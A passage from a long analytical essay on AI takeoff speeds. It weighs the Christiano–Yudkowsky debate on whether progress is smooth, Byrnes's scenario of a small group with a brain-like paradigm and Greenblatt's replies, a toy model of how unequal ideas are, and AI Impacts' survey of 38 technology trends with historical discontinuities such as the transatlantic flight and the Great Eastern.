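Eight people designed the Transformer, but one case doesn't show how often such a small group will make such a large advance, so forecasters also argue from how inventions generally come about. The best-known argument for smooth progress depends on the number of researchers. In a crowded field, somebody finds each intermediate step and puts it to use, while in a field of five people, several steps may be made at once.

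### Christiano's argument for smooth progress

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives the version that later writers mostly respond to. It runs roughly like this:

1. For most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the full one.
2. The slightly worse version is almost as useful.
3. If many people are trying, somebody will therefore build the worse version before anybody builds the better one.
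4. So when the better version arrives, it improves only a little on what already exists.

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano also argued that an obviously valuable goal attracts many people, who try many approaches. Most of the remaining chances for a big jump are therefore in fields where success would earn little at first. He thinks the Wright brothers had few rivals because an aircraft had to become much better than theirs before it mattered commercially.

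Christiano treats these as two separate regularities, and either one makes a sudden jump unlikely. If a valuable technology usually takes a great deal of work, a small team can rarely finish it alone, and if large rewards attract competitors, other teams will usually be working on it too. He considers the claim about work a strong empirical fact and the claim about rewards a slightly weaker one.

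Christiano expects a slow AI takeoff because he thinks investors would fund less powerful systems first. Suppose a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train a less powerful AI that still transformed the world, and would have made enormous profits in those six months. Christiano sees no reason why investors would pass up that opportunity.

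He was not certain of this. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and he gave the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky expects a 10% to 20% chance.

The step about usefulness seems the easiest to doubt. Developers can sell a translation program that gets one sentence in ten wrong, and improve it in public. A mathematical proof with one wrong step may be worth almost nothing until somebody repairs it. Christiano's argument applies much better to technologies that are useful while still flawed, and people disagree about whether the most powerful AI will be one of them.

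### What competitors can miss

Yudkowsky accepts that an invention nearly always has forerunners but denies that they must have had much effect. If a system depends on 20 insights, an earlier one with 19 of them needn't have 95% of its impact. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Yudkowsky's favourite example comes from evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in a mind's design can produce a very large change in what it can do.

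Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Some simple change might have made them much better at both, but natural selection was unlikely to find it. AI companies look for useful abilities on purpose, so they should find such changes early. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales would leap once the company set one up, but few companies would go without one for long.

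The reply weakens the chimpanzee analogy, and it persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on it. But the reply depends on developers measuring the ability that turns out to matter. A company can only optimise for what it tests or sells. If some general skill contributes little to this year's products, the company could neglect it for the same reason evolution did.

Yudkowsky also thinks Christiano expects too much of markets. They disagree partly about secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for important facts that people could discover but that few, if any, know yet. Thiel argues in *Zero to One* that a good start-up depends on a secret. Yudkowsky thinks the path to powerful AI probably contains secrets, and that whoever finds one could pull far ahead. He reads Christiano as saying that a secret can survive only where the industry is tiny and the invention earns almost no money directly.

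Yudkowsky argues that large opportunities go unused, citing the world's poor preparation for Covid-19 and years of bad monetary policy at Japan's central bank. These examples are not very close to AI, because an AI company that finds a much better training method stands to make billions, while the officials responsible for those failures would not have earned that by doing better.

Rob Bensinger, who took part in the same discussions, made the stronger point that even a perfectly efficient market can use only what people know. No investor in 1800 could have priced in nuclear fission, because nobody yet knew the physics. Competition makes people less likely to ignore a good idea they already have, but it can't guarantee that the ideas they haven't had are all small.

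Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that the historical pattern is still evidence. If newly discovered facts rarely have large immediate effects across many fields, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody can name it, and forecasters should expect it to apply to AI unless they know of a relevant difference. Bensinger accepted this as a valid form of argument but doubted that it could justify dismissing the possibility of a sudden breakthrough. Shah would make an exception for something like entirely new physics, but he saw no equivalent in AI because he had no reason to think the brain was fundamentally different from a neural network.

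Money may also buy less than Christiano assumes. Yudkowsky agrees that much research needs 20 or even 200 people, but he thinks that adding core researchers beyond about 50 often doesn't make the group more productive. If so, a company with a thousand times the budget of a start-up could pay for far more computers and experiments without having many more people working out the central idea.

Start-ups that beat rich incumbents look like good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano replied that start-ups making rapid, unpredictable technical progress account for a very small share of overall progress. Another participant suggested counting the failures as well. If start-ups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, the market would be missing a huge opportunity. If they earned only 10%, their successes would look more like ordinary rewards for taking risks.

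That comparison shows whether investors are overlooking start-ups on average, but not whether progress is smooth. Investors could price a thousand long-shot start-ups correctly and still not know which would succeed, or when. Their average forecast would then rise steadily even though the technology advanced in jumps.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a field

Christiano's argument also requires a way to tell whether a field is crowded. One reader of the debate objected that the answer depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were building heavier-than-air machines but many were working on balloons and airships, so the field could count as crowded if it included both.

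The same problem would arise if a small group produced a transformative AI with some unforeseen technology X. A defender of Christiano could say that AI was crowded but technology X was not, so the jump happened as the theory predicts. By that standard, any group that succeeded with a new method would count as working in an uncrowded field, and no jump could count against the theory.

Christiano's answer was to define the field by its task. He would be surprised if a technology that few people work on rapidly overtook the best existing methods at something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He said this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. Defining the field this way makes the theory testable, because observers can choose the task and count the people working on it before they know who will win. They would have to use the same definition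 for tasks on which no newcomer succeeded.

He also expects that when a new technology wins, it will usually have started out worse than the old one and improved faster. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it is ahead. In a large one, he expects people to start investing in it well before then, as they did with solar power, digital computers and deep learning. A forecaster can then extend both technologies' trends and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

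Some apparent jumps would remain, because a private project might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. Its steady improvement would look like a discontinuity to everyone outside it. Christiano thought such surprises were becoming rarer as the field grew.

His answer handles the boundary objection reasonably well, but it gives up some of the argument's apparent forecasting power, because nobody can extrapolate the trend of a technology that does not exist yet. The reader who raised the objection thought a new technology was unlikely to appear in any particular year but would not be very surprised to see one within ten. Christiano partly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years but rather unlikely that it would within five. Five years later, the leading models are still Transformers, although developers train them quite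 differently.

New ideas sometimes keep an existing trend going rather than change it. One participant recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing Moore's law as a chain of separate techniques, each of which works for a while and then gives out. Engineers replaced them often enough to keep the curve steady. A forecaster would probably learn more by asking how often new ideas change a trend's slope than by asking whether they occur.

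A harder problem for Christiano is that the causation may run the other way. A field with many small, profitable improvements to make will attract many workers, because they don't need exceptional talent to contribute and their work pays quickly. A field with only a few large, difficult discoveries to make will stay small. Crowded fields would then progress smoothly because smooth progress had attracted the workers, and adding a thousand researchers to a small field might not make its progress any smoother. Today's large AI workforce would be evidence about the kind of progress available now, but weak evidence about later progress.

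### Byrnes's small group with a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes describes in detail how a small group might get past all of Christiano's safeguards. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects that large language models will never become superintelligent, which he defines as being able to work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He thinks a different paradigm that learns roughly as the brain does will become superintelligent.

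His main evidence that such a paradigm exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as a single general-purpose learning method. The instructions for building a brain must fit into a fairly small genome, yet the same design has let people invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program with comparable abilities. Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful and fairly simple learning method remains undiscovered.

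One objection to expecting a sudden breakthrough is that someone would already have found anything so valuable. Byrnes admits that such breakthroughs are rare where large profits are available, but he offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unresolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof could be hard to find without being long or complicated.

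He thinks the new paradigm would need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a system with human-level ability, though he expects researchers to use somewhat more in practice, perhaps ten H100s, the data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. He also expects training to take less than a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the legal threshold that Anthropic now recommends.

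Byrnes argues that a new method can change how performance scales with compute, and cites the separate curves for LSTMs and Transformers as an example. But this example doesn't favour small groups, because the Transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models.

His most unusual estimate is that, once the new paradigm can do anything that looks impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He expects it to take at most two calendar years, and he does not rule out its happening in a single training run.

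He argues that language models acquire human knowledge easily by imitating text. This makes them useful early, but he thinks they then have trouble going beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the beginning, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Its developers would have to solve nearly all the hard problems before it could do anything that language models can't, so by the time it attracted attention, further training could take it past human level.

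In Byrnes's account, researchers who build toy models and publish them freely do the decisive work, while almost everyone else studies language models. He estimates that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford to use it. He therefore thinks that knowing where every large data centre is would help governments only marginally.

Much of this depends on Byrnes's belief that language models will stall, which he states without arguing for it. That belief has become harder to hold. He expected them to remain ordinary research aids, comparable to a search engine or a programming tool, but METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR also found, however, that people still did the most crucial parts of training. If language models can do much of the research, a small group with a new idea may have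 to compete with companies running thousands of AI researchers. The companies' models might also find the new paradigm first. Byrnes doubted this, but said that if it did happen, he would still worry mainly about what came afterwards.

### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed criticism in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects weaker versions of any new paradigm to come first. Developers could combine an early version with language models, so its gains would partly merge into the existing trend. The first version would also be inefficient. He expects someone with a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

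Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core makes development quick. A 30-page guide could explain the essentials of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to get from those essentials to today's systems. Byrnes had challenged supporters of a slow takeoff to name the bottleneck that would hold a new paradigm back. Greenblatt's answer was efficiency, because a first version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain, and closing that gap would take time.

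They also disagree about what AlphaZero shows. Greenblatt estimates that a similar system needed about 30 to 300 times as much compute to play Go at a strongly superhuman level as at a skilled human level. A company with a large cluster could make that increase quickly, but a group with ten chips could not. He adds that earlier Go programs were already fairly strong before the self-taught ones arrived. By analogy, language models would automate a good deal of human work before the new paradigm overtook them.

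Byrnes accepted that a new method will work badly before it works well. But he claimed that it won't impress anyone until it is nearly finished, because an early version that does less than a language model won't attract much notice. This is a fair answer to the point about weaker versions, but it doesn't address what happens if the first impressive version needs a large cluster. Its inventors would then have to join a large company or persuade investors to fund them, and either way more people would know about it.

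Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version of the scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He assumed that no better-equipped group had built powerful AI first, and he excluded cases where other groups are deliberately holding back. He did not consider the estimate very stable, and said he would go slightly higher out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

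The conditions are narrow, so the 3% is not his probability that a new idea will produce a surprise of any kind. He gave about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress would come before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one would come at some point before extreme superintelligence. He thinks people working on AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility. A large company could make such an advance at least as easily as an independent team.

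Greenblatt also treats the boom in AI investment as modest evidence for the gradual view, weighing it at about two to one. The gradual view predicted heavy spending on AI before it became superintelligent, while the basement scenario predicted little either way. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give the basement scenario a one in three chance.

Another commenter argued that natural selection changes a design in small steps, and each step usually has to be useful by itself. If the brain's learning method contains 20 separate innovations, an AI with only some of them should therefore still be useful, though it might be very expensive to run or have roughly the abilities of an unskilled worker. Finding the remaining innovations could take years.

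But the commenter pointed out that all 20 could be useful and one of them could still supply most of the value. A further reply added that researchers copying the brain won't necessarily find its parts in the order they evolved. Early steam engines worked, and engineers improved them gradually, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

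### How unequal ideas are

Both the evolutionary argument and Christiano's depend on how the value of research is distributed. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that it is spread over many small advances, so no group can get far ahead by finding just one. According to Astral Codex Ten, he compared AI's arrival to the Industrial Revolution in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. People invented gears, steam engines and railways over many decades, each building on the last, and industrialisation did not happen at any single moment.

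Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. That now looks unlikely, but his claim about research does not depend on it. If the claim is right, adding researchers makes progress smoother for much the same reason that adding customers makes an insurer's costs steadier. But if a few ideas are worth more than all the rest together, averaging over more researchers may not make progress smooth.

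A toy model makes the difference clear. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data on real research. Suppose that each group in a field has one idea, and that the value of each idea is random and independent of the others. In the first version, values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance that an idea is worth more than x is e^(−x). Very good ideas are then rare. With n groups, the average value of the best idea is

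1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is 1.83 for three groups and 5.19 for a hundred. The best idea beats the second best by 1 on average, however many groups there are. With three groups, the second-best idea is worth only 0.83 on average, so a lead of 1 is huge. With a hundred it is worth 4.19, and the same lead is about a quarter of that.

The second version uses a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier tail, meaning that it produces extreme values much more often. The chance that an idea is worth more than x is now

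x^(−α)

for any x above 1, where a smaller α makes very large ideas more common. The logarithm of a Pareto value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The average lead on the logarithmic scale is therefore 1/α, whether there are three groups or ten thousand. A constant gap in logarithms is a constant ratio, so crowding does nothing to shrink the leader's relative advantage.

The chance that the best idea is worth more than twice the second best is 2 ÷ (n + 1) in the exponential version and 2^(−α) in the Pareto version:

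| Number of groups | Exponential: average best idea | Exponential: chance that the best is worth over twice the second | Pareto with α = 1: the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.83 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 5.19 | 2% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 0.02% | 50% |

The two kinds of field are hard to tell apart by this measure when there are three groups, but they behave very differently when there are a hundred. Crowding smooths progress only if very large ideas are rare enough. The chance of a twofold lead is 25% at α = 2 and 12.5% at α = 3, and in both cases it does not fall as more groups join.

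The model covers only a single round of ideas and leaves out much of what Christiano's argument relies on. Real groups copy one another, build on earlier work and move toward whatever seems promising, all of which could narrow the leader's advantage even if the ideas were very unequal. But the largest companies can test many more ideas than a small team can, so a few of them may make most of the useful discoveries in a field that looks crowded.

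When jumps are counted in years, their size also depends on how fast the field progresses. With α = 1, the average logarithmic lead corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. On a measure that grows 5% a year, a jump of that size equals about 20 years of progress. On effective compute, which grows much faster, it equals less than five months. If a crowded field progresses faster, its jumps will look smaller in years even when its best ideas are just as far ahead of the rest.

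## What a survey of 38 technology trends found about sudden jumps

Christiano and Yudkowsky both appeal to how technology usually advances. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers at AI Impacts looked for a base rate of sudden jumps, meaning how often they have happened in comparable past cases. The researchers measured discontinuities in trends ranging from building heights to syphilis deaths, and asked what the jumps had in common.

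### How the researchers chose and extended the trends

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggested examples of sudden jumps by asking online, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each one they investigated, the researchers looked for a measure with usable historical data, and they dropped many because they couldn't find enough. They also avoided measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as one grocery store's weekly seltzer deliveries to Katja Grace's street. When the group wrote up its method, it had not yet examined or finished about fifty of the suggestions. The published survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas.

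When it was unclear whether a trend was linear or exponential, the researchers treated it as exponential. If progress sped up, they generally kept the old trend for the first two faster data points and began a new one at the third.

Under this rule, a measure that only starts to rise faster can count as having jumped. Suppose a measure has been rising by one unit a year, then starts rising steadily by 20 units a year, with a new record every two years. The first record of the faster period is 40 units above the previous record, which is 40 years of progress at the old rate. Because that progress took two years, it counts as a 38-year discontinuity.

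### Ten large jumps

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, produced by 63 events. Most occurred in trends so ragged that a departure meant little. Only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also worth at least a century of progress. Ten events produced the 14, because one event can break several records at once:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
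| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
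| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly 1% per decade. AI Impacts also gives a rate of 0.02% when all years of all trends are pooled, but thousands of early years with poor data lower it.

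Only about one new data point in 70 was a large, robust discontinuity, but on average these jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend. Someone who extended each curve from record to record would seldom have been wrong by a century, but would have failed to predict that 14%.

That was more than Grace had expected. In an earlier assessment, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years and called them rare. Part of the increase comes from calculating every step systematically, which reveals departures from the trend that nobody would notice by eye.

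The ten events are also not fully independent. Four of them come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern*, also one of the ten, laid the second telegraph cable. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI: image recognition and the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. Neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. The chess rating rose so evenly that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out.

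### Jumps in features and changes of pace

AI Impacts separated features, which are desirable but not the main purpose of a technology, from measures of how well the technology does its job. The size of a ship is a feature, while the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day is close to a measure of how well a cotton gin does its job. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The six trends that measured overall product performance had two discontinuities in total, neither of them large.

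The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, shows how one feature of a technology can jump. It could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but the shell was small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth these sacrifices.

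This pattern fits Christiano's claim that progress is smooth on the things people try hardest to improve. But six performance trends is a small sample, and people may be more likely to notice and suggest jumps in features. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump on one narrow test should be less surprising than a jump on an index that combines many tests.

Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. By a quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 a year after it. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-propelled car and by 164 a year soon after it.

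Grace thinks that someone who has just seen a discontinuity should expect more fast progress. But the rule for starting new trends may partly explain the link, since a faster pace can by itself register as a jump. She also warned that the count needed checking before anyone relied on it.

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), also from AI Impacts, reports a similar pattern in case histories. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented. Computer hardware is a counterexample, because its progress stayed remarkably smooth even though the underlying technology changed several times.

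Korzekwa also found that famous inventions often followed lesser-known advances large enough to shrink or remove the apparent jump. For example, the argon flash, an intense light source driven by explosives, came before the laser. Christiano's argument predicts such forerunners. Korzekwa did not test the patterns statistically and estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

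### How steady progress can break a record all at once

Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic at an average of 106 knots, about four times the liners' record. But aircraft had not suddenly become fast. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had a top speed of around 30 miles per hour, about the record average for a liner in 1909. As Grace points out, if the machine had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity.

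The first aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. For 16 years aircraft became faster without affecting the speed record for the crossing. Once they could fly far enough, the record rose by all of those gains at once.

The size of the jump depended on how slowly ships had been improving as well as how fast the plane was. The 351-year figure implies that liners had been gaining a little over a fifth of a knot a year. At that rate, they would have needed about 360 years to gain the 80 knots by which the plane led, and subtracting the ten years since the last liner record gives roughly the reported figure. A jump like this requires a new technology that improves faster than the established one, and a barrier that keeps it from competing until it is well ahead.

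As Christiano would expect, a slightly worse version came first. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, another aircraft crossed in stages, but it took more than ten days, which was slower than the liners' record. The non-stop flight was not much use to travellers either, and ended in a crash landing in Ireland. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates mass air travel across the Atlantic from a landing in 1945 with 12 passengers. By 1950, 312,000 people a year were crossing by air.

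With the intercontinental missile, the barrier itself forced the jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile fired at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance R = v² ÷ g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is therefore

√(g × R ÷ 2)

Over 1,600 miles, this gives about 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft in the earlier record crossed at 288 knots in 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7 flew at around 10,000 knots in 1957. The R-7 would have been less than a century ahead of trend only if it had flown at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

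The German V-2 supports Grace's point that an observer could have forecast the jump. In 1944 a V-2 reached an altitude of about 175 kilometres. By the same simplified physics, a rocket that can climb that high can travel about 350 kilometres when launched at 45 degrees, with a horizontal speed of roughly 2,500 knots. Rockets were already almost nine times as fast as the best transatlantic aircraft of the following year, and had to become only 2.7 times faster to cross the ocean. The calculation doesn't show when rockets would make the crossing, but it does show that the speed record would jump when they did.

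The right curve is easier to pick afterwards, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere points out in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* about record times for travelling around the world. Ships, aircraft and spacecraft took over from one another, and nobody could have predicted rockets by extending the steady gains of 19th-century ships. The size of the jump again depends on the scale. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of trend measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead on a logarithmic scale.

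The Atlantic telegraph also had to overcome a barrier of distance. Telegraphs already worked on land, but no cable carried a message across the ocean until 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that considering only transatlantic messages made a discontinuity more likely, because it excluded land-based systems such as chains of semaphore towers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used a broader measure, the amount of information sent multiplied by the distance, and found no discontinuity of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. In 2023 the group added a warning that this page contained uncorrected errors, though it thought the conclusion was probably unaffected.

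These cases partly support both sides of the dispute. The winning technology performed poorly at first and improved steadily, as Christiano expects, but people who followed only the established technology still saw a sudden jump.

### The *Great Eastern*, a jump that led to little

The *Great Eastern* was about six times larger by volume than any other ship when it launched in 1858. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), no ship was longer until 1899, and none had a greater gross tonnage until 1901. Sempere measured the jump by length, which was not quite twice that of earlier ships, and put it at about 41 years instead of 400.

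The ship was a commercial failure. Its owners had intended it for voyages to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic on that route. They used it on the Atlantic, where it could not compete with ships already in service, and in 1864, after years of losses, it was sold to a company that used it to lay cable. No other shipbuilder matched its size for about four decades, so the record did not start a period of faster growth.

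The hyperbola that fit the past growth of naval ships also predicted their later growth poorly, since it implied ships of unlimited size by about 1869.

Sempere takes the ship as a proof of concept that one person who explores, or ignores economic incentives, can cause a fairly large discontinuity. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have been decisive, and the iron double hull was innovative. But Korzekwa argues that many records for ships and buildings were set mainly because somebody had the means and the desire to build something big. Such jumps are weak evidence for the small-group view of AI, because the closest equivalent would be a company training a far larger model than anyone else, which would be visible in compute totals.

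Such a jump would also be modest by the survey's standards. In the comments on Sempere's later study, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one reader imagined a secret trillion-dollar AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate compute was growing then, spending ten thousand times as much would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the same increase would put it about six and a half years ahead.

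### What the survey can't say about small groups

AI Impacts did not record how many people worked on each technology, so its results can't confirm that small communities produce more jumps. Grace's open questions include whether trends have fewer jumps when more people are trying directly to improve them.

The survey's closest evidence on this question comes from records for crossing the Atlantic. Between 1841 and 1909, shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner. The record rose in small steps, with only one discontinuity, equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. In the age of aircraft, fewer people seem to have cared about the crossing record, and the steps were larger. AI Impacts treats this as weak support for the idea that neglected measures jump more. However, ships and aircraft differ in many other ways, and a record can be neglected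 even when the field is large, as many people were building aircraft in the 1940s.

The case histories allow a rough sorting of the ten events by the size of the group behind each, though this sorting is an interpretation that AI Impacts did not make. The pyramid, the Paris Gun, the atomic bomb and the missile were state projects. The bomb cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, although its scientific basis came from a much smaller community.

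Four other events involved both a few decisive people and a large organisation. Two engineers designed the *Great Eastern*, but building it took a shipyard. Cyrus Field drove the two telegraph projects, and according to The Durango Herald, his company had backing from the American and British governments. The George Washington Bridge depended on a theory, still unconfirmed at the time, that the deck of a very long bridge could be less stiff than engineers had assumed. Othmar Ammann designed a deck about 350 times as long as it was thick, when the usual ratio was 60, and building the bridge took many people.

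The other two are closer to being cases of a few people succeeding with modest means. Alcock and Brown flew as a crew of two, but wartime industry had produced their bomber. The superconductor came out of laboratory work, a year after two researchers found the first material of its kind.

On this reading, small groups backed by large organisations account for more of the list than independent teams do. The sorting is still poor evidence of how often small groups produce jumps. People tend to credit one person with the work of many, which makes groups look smaller than they were. Even if small groups had made all ten jumps, estimating a rate would require knowing how many others worked for decades on trends that never jumped.

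### From 32% to 24%, and to 5% for AI

AI Impacts calls the 32% figure something like an upper bound on the base rate for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to have jumped. The bound is only approximate, since some of the data covered only part of a trend's history and may have missed other jumps.

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. The list included aviation, candle making, condoms and roller coasters. After reading about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies. This approach covers technologies that nobody has good numbers for, but it relies on one person's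 impressions, and Sempere admitted that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many.

The rate would be lower under AI Impacts' stricter standard. Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve big jumps would prove large and robust, which leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had studied eight of the 50. Sempere had rated seven of those as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three of those seven. Applying that proportion to all twelve gives about five technologies, or 10%. The two estimates are close, but the second is based on only seven cases.

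Both figures are chances that a technology will jump at some point in its history. For technologies that do jump, Sempere put the chance in any one year at roughly 1%, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. The chance for an arbitrary technology is then about 0.1% a year, close to AI Impacts' figure. For AI, Sempere raised the estimates by intuition to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity and, if one is going to happen, a chance of perhaps 2% a year.

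Rohin Shah thought 24% was a reasonable probability for a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but he defended about 5% for the one that matters most in the takeoff debate. His main reason was that this jump would have to come at a particular time, around when AI reaches human-level ability. He also expected people to have found most of the easy large gains already, because the field is about 60 years old and well funded. Besides his point about new physics, he argued that the jump would be far larger than most of those on Sempere's list. These reasons would have put his estimate well below 5%, but he kept it higher to allow for the chance that his whole way of thinking about the problem was wrong.

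Shah also went through the twelve big jumps and doubted that most were relevant to AI. A sudden rise in the use of petroleum, for example, doesn't show that people could suddenly heat their homes much better. He accepted printing as relevant and, more tentatively, rockets and aluminium, but warned that he knew little about most of these fields. Printing matters for the small-group view because it suggests that a large industry can have a very small field of research behind it. Shah estimated that copying manuscripts took about 25,000 person-years of labour a year when Gutenberg's press appeared, and he presumed that far less work was going into improving the process.

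Shah's strongest reason seems to be the argument from timing, because it holds whatever one thinks about neural networks. The argument from effort assumes an answer to the question that AI Impacts left open.

These rates are hard to apply to effective compute, which grows so fast that even a ten-year jump is practically impossible. One critic of Sempere's study thought the distinction nearly useless for judging risk, because anyone with enough archives and hindsight can find a measure that rose smoothly. The critic proposed asking instead whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them, and gave the example of how large ships appeared to the Aztecs.

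## Flight, nuclear fission and superconductors: three breakthroughs by small groups

Individual cases can show how many people were behind an advance, which AI Impacts' survey left out. Powered flight, nuclear fission and high-temperature superconductivity all began with a few people, whose papers, letters and memoirs make it possible to compare the cases on five points: how many people and how much money the advance took, what the earlier trend was, how large the jump was, who foresaw it and who denied it could happen, and how fast others joined in.

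### Two brothers and a machinist

Wilbur and Orville Wright ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and began experimenting with gliders in 1900 as a sport. They write in *The early history of the airplane* that they paid for everything themselves and at first spent only what they could afford for recreation. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) repeats a biographer's figure of less than $1,000 for their total spending. Charlie Taylor, the shop's machinist, did the machine work on their engine.

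The Wrights' tiny team belonged to a larger field. *Social Networks in Early Aviation History* (2014) describes a network of more than 80 people and institutions between 1810 and 1910. Meyer (2013), in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*, compares the experimenters' methods to open-source software development, because they published their results, wrote to and visited one another, and copied earlier designs. The Wrights took their braced biplane design from Octave Chanute, an engineer who also visited their camp and lent them an assistant.

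By 1900 many of the others trying to build aircraft had stopped. Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000 and given up, and the French government had funded a machine by Clément Ader that failed. Otto Lilienthal in Germany and Percy Pilcher in England had died in glider accidents. The Wright brothers recalled that the public classed anyone who still believed in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion. This only partly fits Christiano's explanation that the Wrights had few rivals because early aircraft would earn little, since some backers had been willing to pay a great deal and the failures had discouraged them.

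### Control before power

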